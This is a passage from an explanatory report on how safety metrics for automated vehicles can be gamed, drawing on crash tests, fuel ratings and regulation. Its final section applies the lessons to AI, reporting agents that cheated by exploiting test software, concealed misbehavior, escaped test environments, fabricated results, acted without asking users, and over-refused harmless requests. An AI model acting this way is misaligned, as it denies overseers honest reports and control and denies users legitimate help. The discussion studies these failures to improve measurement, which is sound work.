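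A counter-metric is a metric chosen to expose this kind of false improvement. DX's *The two design flaws that make your metrics easy to game*, a company blog post, calls it a "tension metric". According to the post, a system is riskiest when it has only one measurement and ties a reward directly to it.

### Four metrics and their counter-metrics

| Metric | A wrong way to improve it | Counter-metric |
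|---|---|---|
| Hard-braking rate | Ignore weak signs of danger | Missed threats in replayed scenarios |
| Conflict count | Wait for very long gaps, or leave very long gaps in traffic | Delay, and how often other drivers cut in |
| Takeover count | Have safety drivers wait longer | Simulated outcomes had nobody intervened |
| Progress | Take risky gaps and roll through stop signs | Rule violations |

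To count missed threats, the developer has to collect recordings of real threats, run each new release on them and check whether it responds in time.

For conflicts, measuring delay would have exposed the 12-second gap in the left-turn example, which lengthened the wait but removed no conflicts.

In the safety-driver example, the software was heading for a collision in 2 of the 200 takeovers (1%) when drivers intervened early, and in 2 of the 20 (10%) when they waited longest. From this increase, the developer could tell that the drivers' behavior had changed rather than the software.

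Metrics for progress and rule violations limit each other, since a vehicle that hardly moves will break few rules. The developer should count violations from recordings instead of relying on citations.

### Two limits on the braking threshold

Suppose the developer in the braking example requires its vehicles to brake hard at most 40 times per 100,000 miles and to respond to at least 80% of real threats.

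| Threshold | Hard brakes | Real threats responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 98% | Fails: too much hard braking |
| 2 | 31 | 84% | Passes |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | Fails: too many missed threats |

Any threshold between about 1.87 and 2.16 passes. If managers still reward the team for less hard braking, the team will choose 2.16, where the vehicle responds to exactly 80% of threats and expected crashes are 1.16 per 100,000 miles, compared with 0.95 at 1.87. The counter-metric therefore limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to raise the threshold. Without it, the team might have chosen a threshold of 3, with 2.5 expected crashes per 100,000 miles.

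The limits also rule out the safest threshold, about 1.7, because the vehicle would brake hard 51 times, more than the 40 allowed. Choosing a better limit would require knowing how dangerous unneeded braking is compared with a missed threat.

Checking the 80% requirement takes a lot of driving because the vehicle meets only 10 real threats per 100,000 miles. For a true rate of 84% to be two standard errors above 80%, the developer needs about 340 threats, or 3.4 million miles. Replaying a stored library of threats avoids driving that distance for every release, but after many releases, engineers may have tuned the software to that library.

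### How the combining rule changes the winner

With several metrics, a developer needs a rule for choosing between releases that do well on different ones. Suppose three releases differ in their sensing and planning:

| Release | Real threats responded to | Hard brakes per 100,000 miles | Progress | Weighted sum | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 60 | 60% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
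| Moderate | 84% | 31 | 80% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Brisk | 70% | 10 | 100% | 0.87 | 0 |

Brisk scores highest on the weighted sum, which gives equal weight to the response rate, progress and a smoothness score that falls from 1 at no hard brakes to 0 at 100. The gated score is the average of smoothness and progress if the release responds to at least 80% of threats, and 0 otherwise. Moderate scores highest on it and is also the only release that meets the minimum standards of at most 40 hard brakes and a response rate of at least 80%. Cautious ranks first under strict priority, which compares releases on response rate first and uses the other metrics only to break ties.

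With the crash odds from the braking example, expected crashes are 0.76 for Cautious, 1.03 for Moderate and 1.53 for Brisk. The weighted sum therefore selects the most dangerous release, Brisk, while strict priority selects Cautious, which is the safest but also the slowest. Different numbers could reverse this result, and each rule has its own loophole.

A weighted sum lets a team make up for missed threats with comfort or speed. Here, raising the response rate by one percentage point adds as much to the score as removing one hard brake, even though it prevents 0.05 crashes per 100,000 miles and removing an unneeded hard brake prevents only 0.01. Whoever sets the weights can also choose the winner. If smoothness and progress share the remaining weight equally, Brisk wins when the response rate has less than 59% of the weight, Moderate wins between 59% and 69%, and Cautious wins above that.

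A gate prevents this trade below the limit but gives no credit for exceeding it. If the gate requires software to respond to 80% of threats, a team at 95% can let its rate fall to 80% in return for a smoother, faster ride. A team that improves from 60% to 79% gets no credit, which makes a gated score hard to learn from. A gate on each simulated plan can also be weaker than it looks, as PDMS's tolerance of collision risk showed.

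Teams can get past minimum standards by trying repeatedly. Suppose a release responds to 75% of threats in the long run, and passing requires it to respond to at least 80 of the 100 threats in a test. It has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If a team submits ten such releases and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. Releases tested on the same recordings would have correlated results, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 15%.

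When metrics are ranked in strict priority, a team has an incentive to push the top one to an extreme. With a braking threshold of 0, the vehicle responds to 99.9% of threats and ranks above all three releases, although it has about 5 expected crashes. The lower metrics would almost never matter, because two releases seldom tie exactly. Engineers can treat results within one percentage point as a tie, but if they compare each release only with the previous one, the response rate could fall by ten points over ten releases.

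### Secrecy, randomization and other design tools

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes methods for making any metric harder to game. Manheim mainly has people and institutions in mind, but the methods also apply to software that companies tune.

A regulator could keep its test scenarios secret. Manheim argues that secrecy works when people understand the goal well enough to pursue it without knowing the metric. Over time they infer the metric from the results, so it is best to use a secret test once and then change it. Manheim's 2018 preprint, *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, adds that people who know the usual types of question still have an unfair advantage. In driving, that would favor companies that had taken the test before.

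Secrecy also makes a test less useful to engineers, who can't fix a fault if they learn only that the release failed. A developer could use an open set of scenarios to find faults and a hidden set to decide on releases, and move hidden scenarios to the open set after use. The hidden test would then keep changing, making scores from different years harder to compare.

An evaluator could also draw the weights at random after a company submits its software. Manheim expects this to make gaming harder and less rewarding on average, but warns that it may seem unfair and weaken motivation. With a weighted sum, random weights may not change behavior, because the average score over random weights equals the score at the average weights. If the response rate is equally likely to count for 40% or 80% of the score, a team that cares only about its average score will do what it would have done at a fixed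 60%. Choosing test routes at random seems more useful, because a company can't rely on preparing for only a few streets.

Diversification means adding metrics for what the existing ones don't cover. Manheim argues that even a rough measure can help, because leaving something out gives it a weight of zero. But each new metric brings new ways to game it, and a team with thirty metrics may struggle to decide what to work on.

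Finally, an evaluator could choose the metrics after seeing how the vehicles drove. Companies can't tune to metrics that haven't been chosen yet, but a company that scores poorly may suspect that the evaluator chose them to produce that result. Manheim suggests that an uninvolved party make the choice, and that it only drop or reweight metrics from a list announced in advance. The feedback would still come too late for weekly engineering decisions.

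A precaution that takes less work, which Manheim calls pre-gaming, is to imagine how someone would cheat a metric before adopting it. He also discusses RAND's 2018 framework for automated vehicles, under which measures should be valid, feasible, reliable and hard to manipulate. He notes that the framework's discussion of leading measures leaves out an earlier point, that a measure should have a causal, physics-based link to harm. This link matters because metrics without it are the easiest to improve without making anyone safer.

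### Stopping at "good enough"

Another way to reduce gaming is to set an acceptable standard and take any option that meets it, rather than maximizing. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. In the braking example, the team would accept any threshold from 1.87 to 2.16 and would have no reason to keep reducing hard braking until the response rate reached its limit.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support for limited optimization. In its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. But for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present situation if the system's capabilities are limited enough. The result doesn't identify which proxy a developer should use or how far to optimize it.

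Limits can become targets too. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log duty hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the limit as possible, and crews may now be more overworked than before. Similarly, a team whose vehicles brake hard 20 times per 100,000 miles might treat a limit of 40 as permission for them to drive less carefully.

Satisficing can also make people complacent, as Manheim argues happened with some emissions-credit schemes. If the standard is responding to 80% of threats, a team that could respond to 95% gets no credit for doing so. The developer can raise the standard as the technology improves, but if it does so after every release, the team is in effect maximizing again.

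### Errors that several metrics share

Moving test miles to easier roads can lower the rates of hard braking, conflicts, takeovers and rule violations all at once. None of the counter-metrics for those four would reveal the change unless the developer tested every release on the same routes. Manheim makes a similar point about schools, where testing more subjects doesn't help if students cheat on every test.

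Perception errors can also affect every metric in a suite. A developer may calculate TTC, predicted collisions and hard braking from the objects that the vehicle's software reports. If the software misses a pedestrian, all three can look good. The pedestrian will also be missing from the library of threats if the developer uses the same software to build it.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a preprint on AI agents, bases a limit on gaming on the chance that a cheat passes every check. If check k catches a cheat with probability sₖ, that chance is

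(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Three checks that each catch half of all cheats would let 12.5% through if the checks are independent, but 50% if all three catch the same half.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure how much such overlap costs. They study AI models that score other models' answers, but their formulas apply to any set of metrics that estimate the same quality. If J metrics have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

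J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent metrics. Ten metrics with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss from picking the best of K candidates by their average score. Compared with the truly best candidate, the chosen one is worse on average by at most

2σ √(2 ln K / J_eff),

where σ is the typical error of a single metric. For 100 software releases, the bound is 6.1σ with one metric, 4.5σ with ten metrics correlated at 0.5, and 1.9σ with ten independent ones. More candidates raise the bound only slowly. These are worst-case limits, and they hold only if very large errors are extremely rare.

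A developer can't detect a fully shared error by comparing the metrics. If every metric overrates a release by the same amount, its scores match those of a release that really is that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting the error requires outside information or further assumptions. In driving, roadside cameras or injury claims could provide that information. Random errors in the outside source would look like an error shared by all the metrics, but a second outside source with unrelated errors can correct for this.

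Experiments with language models show both the value and the limits of combining scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict which answers people will prefer and combined them in groups of five. The groups were better training targets than single models, especially when their members had been trained separately from the start. But all five models shared some errors. Summarizers tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those tuned for quality wrote ones that were too long. Using the lowest of the five scores generally worked worse than using the mean or median.

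In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems with the combined verdicts of several evaluators as its reward. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

Both experiments combined several estimates of the same quantity, so their results show the risk of shared errors. They are weaker evidence against pairing counter-metrics such as hard braking and missed threats, which measure different things and should move in opposite directions when someone games one of them.

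### Selective reporting

A larger set of metrics also gives a company more results to choose from. Suppose a new release is no better than the old one on any of 20 metrics, and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. If the metrics are independent, the chance that at least one does is 64%, and the company can publish only that result.

The usual remedy is to name the metrics in advance and publish all of them. This conflicts with another approach, choosing the metrics afterward, which prevents companies from tuning to them but gives the evaluator the same freedom to pick. Manheim suggests using an uninvolved evaluator and announcing the list in advance, which is a reasonable compromise.

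### What theory has proved about combined scores

A developer who maximizes a sum of metrics is again optimizing a single target. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change in behavior raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. They prove that if a system can choose any behavior, including random mixtures of actions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviors exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. A weighted sum of reward functions is a reward function, so the result also applies to weighted sums. In the geometric terms of Karwowski and colleagues, some step raises one reward and lowers the other unless the two rewards point in the same direction.

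The result is less severe when the set of behaviors is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which corrects one of the theorems, states that for almost any such set there is a useful proxy that differs from the true reward but isn't hackable.

With 70% of the weight on response rate, the weighted sum ranks the three releases in the same order as their expected crashes. A fourth release can break that match. If it responds to 99% of threats, brakes hard 90 times and makes full progress, it scores 0.86, ahead of Cautious at 0.82, even though it has more expected crashes (0.85 compared with 0.76).

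*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too restrictive, because a proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if optimization would never lead to them. Skalse and colleagues also call their definitions conservative and leave open when limited optimization of a hackable proxy is safe.

Averaging metrics may not help with the heavy-tailed errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang study. The average of ten independent power-law errors still has a power-law tail, because one extreme error can dominate it. A median limits the effect of one extreme error, but not of an error that most of the metrics share. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies might weaken Goodhart effects, but they list this as future work.

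*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes proxies that leave out something people value. If the things people value compete for limited resources, and each gain is worth less than the one before, maximizing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. The loss can be arbitrarily large if a neglected quality can fall far enough.

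A version of their example shows why a wider suite of metrics can still help. Suppose four qualities add up to the total value, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. A balanced system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only three qualities and the fourth falls to zero, the total is 17.3. If the proxy covers two and the others fall to zero, the total is 14.1, and if it covers only one, the total is 10.

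Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep benefiting from a system if they regularly change its proxy to cover the qualities that matter most at the time and the system changes little between revisions. This assumes that the system doesn't waste resources and that people know which qualities those are. A developer could revise its metrics every few releases and limit how much the driving changes in between. But the developer would need evidence of actual harm to know which neglected quality to add.

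## Testing a metric suite against real harm

Suppose a developer has shown that its vehicles crash less when they brake hard less often, and then tunes them to reduce hard braking. The evidence comes from how the vehicles drove before tuning. Tuning changes how they respond to danger, so the developer has to measure whether less hard braking still goes with fewer crashes in the tuned vehicles.

### Measuring the link again after tuning

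The earlier braking example shows how misleading an old measurement can be. At a threshold of 2, the vehicle has roughly one expected crash for every 30 hard brakes. If engineers raise the threshold to 3, it brakes hard only about six times per 100,000 miles. The old ratio would imply 0.2 expected crashes over that distance, but the true number is 2.5, about twelve times as many.

Much of the evidence for surrogate metrics comes from human drivers. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of these metrics to a UN working group, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The test used SHRP2, a set of recordings of everyday American driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Each metric's score is the chance that it rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5.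 Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time-to-collision (TTC) scored 0.832.

These results are good, but they come from drivers whom nobody had tuned to either metric. An automated vehicle tuned to keep a long TTC may crash in other ways, such as by hitting a pedestrian it never detected. Updates add to the problem because, as Simpson points out, conventional type approval would assess a vehicle only as it was when it entered service.

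### Crash tests on the other side of the car

Crash ratings are a well-documented case of checking a metric again after manufacturers have tuned to it. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced its small-overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. Thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

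IIHS then ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one performed at a good level, while three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened. In a Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the door-hinge pillar tore off. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies this intrusion as the main reason for the different ratings.

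The driver-side improvements were real, but they didn't always extend to the passenger side. Engineers couldn't reliably identify the affected vehicles by looking at them. With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides, yet two of the SUVs that looked symmetrical also had substantially more intrusion on the passenger side.

IIHS's older moderate-overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, suggests why. When IIHS ran it on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries with right-hand-drive cars test that side, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has a reason to strengthen both. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so some of the imbalance followed from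 a reasonable choice of priorities. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals may also make the driver's side slightly stronger in any car.

Testing the passenger side appears to have fixed most of the structural problem. IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating for its top award for 2018. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that no midsize car in the first round had a poor or marginal structure, though passengers' heads still needed better protection. *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (FenderBender, 2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs had earned good ratings by April 2018. Both groups of vehicles were small, so the rise from one in seven to five in seven is only a rough measure of the improvement.

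A developer of automated vehicles can copy the 2016 study by testing each release on situations that its engineers did not tune for. If pedestrians in the stored scenarios mostly step out from the right, the developer can have them step out from the left and check whether the vehicle still stops.

### Fuel ratings and fuel use

Fuel ratings are easier to check than safety metrics, because every car burns fuel on every trip. Reynaert and Sallee (2016), in *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, found that manufacturers' gaming of official fuel-consumption ratings increased sharply after aggressive policy reforms. Once policy gave the rating more weight, manufacturers had more to gain from improving it without reducing fuel consumption on the road by as much.

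Reynaert and Sallee also estimated how gaming affected buyers. Gaming leads some people to choose the wrong car, but it also lowers prices because it costs manufacturers less than real fuel savings would. In their model, buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by choosing the wrong car. Gaming can still harm people who didn't buy the car, because it undermines a policy meant to reduce carbon emissions. Similarly, a robotaxi tuned to a weak safety metric might give passengers cheaper and faster trips while exposing pedestrians to more risk.

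In 2017 the European Union replaced its laboratory test for fuel consumption with a more demanding one, and it later required new cars to record how much fuel they use on the road. The new test is harder to game, but manufacturers can tune for it too. With the road records, regulators can keep measuring the gap between rated and actual fuel consumption. For automated vehicles, they could similarly keep comparing surrogate metrics with injuries, but this would take far longer.

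### How many crashes the check needs

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new release crashes 20% more often than the old one. Both releases drive the same distance. If the old one is expected to have m crashes, the new one is expected to have 1.2m. The difference averages 0.2m, and chance moves it by a standard deviation of √(m + 1.2m), or √(2.2m). With the usual 5% significance level, the average difference has to be 2.8 standard deviations:

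0.2m = 2.8 × √(2.2m), so m = 2.8² × 2.2 / 0.2² ≈ 430.

The developer therefore needs about 430 crashes on the old release and 520 on the new one. At one crash per million miles on the old release, that means 430 million miles on each. A test only for a rise would still need about 340 million miles on each. At four million miles a week, the Waymo fleet would take about four years to complete the full comparison.

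| Rise in crashes to detect | Miles on each release | Time for both at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 billion | 16 years |
| 20% | 430 million | 4 years |
| 50% | 78 million | 39 weeks |
| 100% | 24 million | 12 weeks |

A developer can discover within months that a release has doubled the crash rate, but can easily miss a smaller increase. After ten weeks, with 20 million miles on each release, the test has only about a 9% chance of detecting a 20% rise. "No significant difference" at that point is very weak evidence that the new release is as safe as the old one.

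### What a developer can learn sooner

Pooling releases helps somewhat. A developer can compare the new release with all earlier ones combined, but even an unlimited history only cuts the distance the new release must drive from 430 million miles to about 235 million, because its own crash count is still uncertain. The developer can also compare all releases from the year before a tuning change with all those from the year after. With 200 million miles in each year, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise in the crash rate. But pooling can hide a single bad release. If one release in ten has twice the crash rate of the others and drives a tenth of the miles, the pooled rate rises by only 10%. The fleet may also have moved to different streets between the two years.

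Counting less severe crashes is faster. At the 15 crashes per million miles that Waymo reported for its test vehicles in California, detecting a 20% rise would take 29 million miles on each release, or 14 weeks for both releases. But tuning can reduce minor crashes while increasing serious ones. In the braking example, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 reduces total crashes but increases those that follow a missed threat. If those crashes injure pedestrians and the others only dent bumpers, injuries rise even though the total falls.

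A developer can also reconstruct crashes and near misses in simulation and run both releases on them. Because both releases face the same situations, the developer can compare them using only the situations where their outcomes differ. Suppose that in 1,000 situations, both releases crash in 45 of them, only the old one crashes in 5, and only the new one crashes in 15. The totals are 50 crashes for the old release and 60 for the new one, a gap that chance could easily explain if the releases had faced different situations. But chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 5 to 15 only about 4% of the time.

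*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo predicts collision rates from real collisions, near misses and simulations of what else could have happened. Waymo also tests each release in simulated conflicts that other road users start, and compares the outcomes with those of a model driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. These methods depend on how well the simulator reproduces braking, sensing and other people's reactions. They can also miss faults that a new release introduces, as when a Waymo update led vehicles to drive past stopped school buses.

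A developer can review every serious event without waiting for a minimum number of miles. One crash can't establish a rate, but it can show that a dangerous fault exists and whether the metrics gave any warning. In the braking example, 7% of crashes happen without a hard brake beforehand at a threshold of 1, compared with 78% at a threshold of 2. Ten crashes would usually be enough to notice a change that large. The vehicle is safer at a threshold of 2, but the hard-braking rate now misses most crashes, so the developer should stop using it as a guide to safety.

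### Safeguards in current frameworks

Several frameworks are meant to stop companies from choosing or interpreting metrics to suit themselves. They differ in who can see the data and who makes the final decision.

| Framework | Who sees the data | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's release criteria | Waymo, which has not published its targets | Waymo's Safety Board |
| UL 4600 | The developer and whoever assesses its safety case | The developer, unless a regulator requires the standard |
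| Draft UN regulation | The manufacturer and the authorities it reports to | The approval authority |
| Britain's draft principles | The government, which must publish a yearly report | The Secretary of State for Transport |

Waymo has twelve criteria, which include predicted collisions, compliance with traffic rules, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and impeded progress. Impeded progress covers improper stops and delays to other vehicles, so it works as a counter-metric to excessive caution. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle, which prevents managers from lowering a target after a release misses it. Specialists propose the targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release.

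Waymo also keeps "hillclimbing" metrics, which engineers can measure often to see whether a change improves the software. These metrics only inform the release decision, and Favarò and colleagues write that they are not meant as a cost function for formal optimization. Engineers can still tune to the metrics by keeping changes that improve the scores.

No criterion formally overrides the others, and Waymo combines the results by judgement. The board can therefore stop a release with good results, and Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a deployment. But the board could also approve a release that misses a target. It can limit the risk by capping the miles a release may drive, restricting where it operates and introducing it gradually. A separate team tests the reasoning behind the process, and another reviewer checks that team for bias, but both are internal. Outsiders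 can't tell how demanding the targets are or how often the board has approved a release that missed one. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how companies should show that they are ready for deployment.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Safety performance indicators test the claims in that argument. For example, a developer might claim that its vehicles detect pedestrians in time and set a limit on the rate of late detections. If the rate exceeds the limit, the claim is in doubt even if crashes are falling. This makes it harder to offset a bad result with a good one elsewhere, but the developer still has a lot of influence over the choice of claims and limits.

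The UN rules are not yet in force. The United Nations circulated draft Regulation No. 185 on July 30, 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026). The regulation requires audited safety management, credible test methods and continuous monitoring (UN News, 2026). The rules rely on these and on the safety case more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Manufacturers therefore have fewer fixed tests to tune for, but the authorities need more expertise to judge the evidence.

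Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The definitions of these occurrences matter, as definitions did when companies decided which takeovers to report in California. In October 2026, Britain told the working group that the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent and some units were undefined. The European Commission proposed using objective, measurable classes of occurrence, adding leading indicators, and explicitly linking findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. It also proposed confidentiality rules for shared data, which could determine how much independent researchers see.

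GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal for the accompanying guidance that would separate indicators of how the vehicle drives from indicators of how well the company manages safety. This would help authorities notice a company whose audits go smoothly while its vehicles get worse. Under another proposal for the guidance, manufacturers would analyze every occurrence but would not have to take corrective action after each one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This is sensible when the vehicle did nothing wrong, but it could let the manufacturer explain away a pattern.

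Britain has chosen not to set a numerical target. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. They require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The department considered a target such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, but it expects fleets to be too small in the short to medium term to show whether they have met one. It also notes that collision figures would arrive too late to inform the decision to authorize a vehicle.

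Two of the principles make flattering comparisons harder. Any human benchmark must come from comparable places and circumstances and represent unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding drivers. A company therefore couldn't compare its vehicles on quiet roads with average drivers in city traffic. Vehicles must also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so fewer injuries to passengers would not excuse a large rise in injuries to cyclists.

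The principles could still lead to new proxies. One principle is that vehicles should drive smoothly, and some respondents to an earlier call for evidence described careful driving as avoiding harsh braking. An assessor who measured smoothness by the hard-braking rate would reward vehicles that miss threats and so don't brake for them. Separately testing another principle, which requires timely action on hazards, would help counter this.

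The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the principles when authorizing a vehicle, but no formula determines the decision. The Act also requires yearly monitoring of the fleet and gives the government powers to demand data. The department has not yet chosen the metrics for this monitoring. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

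## What driving metrics teach about measuring AI safety

Developers of general-purpose AI systems also measure safety by proxy. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, in every situation it might face, so the company relies on evaluations and observations in narrower settings. Several of these proxies resemble driving metrics, and developers can similarly improve their scores without making the system safer. The resemblance is weakest for crash records, because many of the harms that worry AI developers leave no such record.

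### Refusal rates and hard braking

A language model sometimes refuses a request, such as one for help making a poison. Like a hard-braking count, a refusal rate includes both justified refusals and needless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. It also leaves out the dangerous requests that the model answers.

Suppose a developer puts 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, to two versions of a model:

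| Version | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 120 | 2% |
| New | 50 | 150 | 2% |

A new version of a model can answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones while its overall refusal rate stays the same. A developer can detect this with two test sets, one of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

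This is easier than in driving, where a vehicle may cover thousands of miles before it meets a real threat, but the labels are less certain. Braking hard for a shadow is a mistake no matter who is in the car, while whether a question about drug doses is harmful depends on who asks and what they do with the answer. Changing the labeling rules can therefore change both rates even if the model stays the same. A test that counts only refusals would also miss answers too vague to help anyone, much as California's new reports miss a vehicle that always brakes just below the reporting threshold.

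AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, have a similar problem with asking permission. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user, according to an interview that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer could fix this by making the agent ask before every step, but users might then approve requests without reading them, and the requests would no longer protect anyone. A developer who counts unauthorized actions should therefore also count needless requests for permission.

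### Incident counts depend on who is looking

A takeover count falls when safety drivers wait longer to take over, just as a count of AI incidents falls when people look less carefully. If a company's AI agents cause 100 incidents and its monitors find 20% of them, the company records 20. If the next model causes 150 and the monitors find 10%, the company records 15 and appears to have improved.

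Published counts are hard to compare for the same reason. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, The Decoder reports. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleged 80 incidents at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The larger number covers only one company, so the two sources probably count different things. Neither source gives the number of tasks the agents performed, so readers can't calculate a rate.

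A company can test its search for incidents by checking whether it finds the ones the company already knows about. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its records after four cybersecurity evaluations had mistakenly connected Claude to the open internet. The search found all four incidents again and no others as severe.

This is useful evidence, but four incidents are a small sample. If the search finds a share d of such incidents, it finds all four with probability d⁴. That probability is about 5% when d is 0.47, so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half. All four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same partner, and a search that finds them may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of incident. METR will investigate the incidents independently and can examine transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

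Incident counts may also rise because agents do more or work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. A company that had restricted the model to short tasks might have recorded fewer incidents, just as a test fleet records fewer on easy roads.

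Fewer incidents can even be a bad sign. METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried that those models had learned to evade detection.

By that reasoning, either a rise or a fall in incidents could be cause for concern, so the count alone can't show whether safety has improved. A developer also needs to measure detection, for instance by provoking known kinds of misbehavior and checking what share the monitors catch. If that share stays the same while the incident rate falls, the improvement is more likely to be real.

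### Benchmarks, cheating and training

AI developers also risk mistaking general capability for safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of language models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise its safety scores just by training a larger model, and present the increase as a safety improvement.

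A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability, because users benefit when a more capable model makes fewer false statements. But a more capable model can also do more damage when it misbehaves, so a developer should show how its model compares with others of similar capability. This problem is milder in driving, because driving well is a large part of what makes a vehicle safe.

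Another difficulty is deciding what counts as success. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In some cases it exploited faults in the test software to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

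| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Changing how cheating is scored multiplies the estimate by about 24, although the model's behavior is the same. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, counting it as success gives credit for breaking the test, and discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

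METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Companies that counted takeovers in California had a similar choice of rules, but outsiders usually saw only the resulting number. METR published all three numbers, so readers can see how much the choice changes the result. Results also depend on the test software around a model. OpenAI notes that a test can understate what a model can do if it leaves out features that help the model. NAVSIM results similarly changed when researchers removed the controller.

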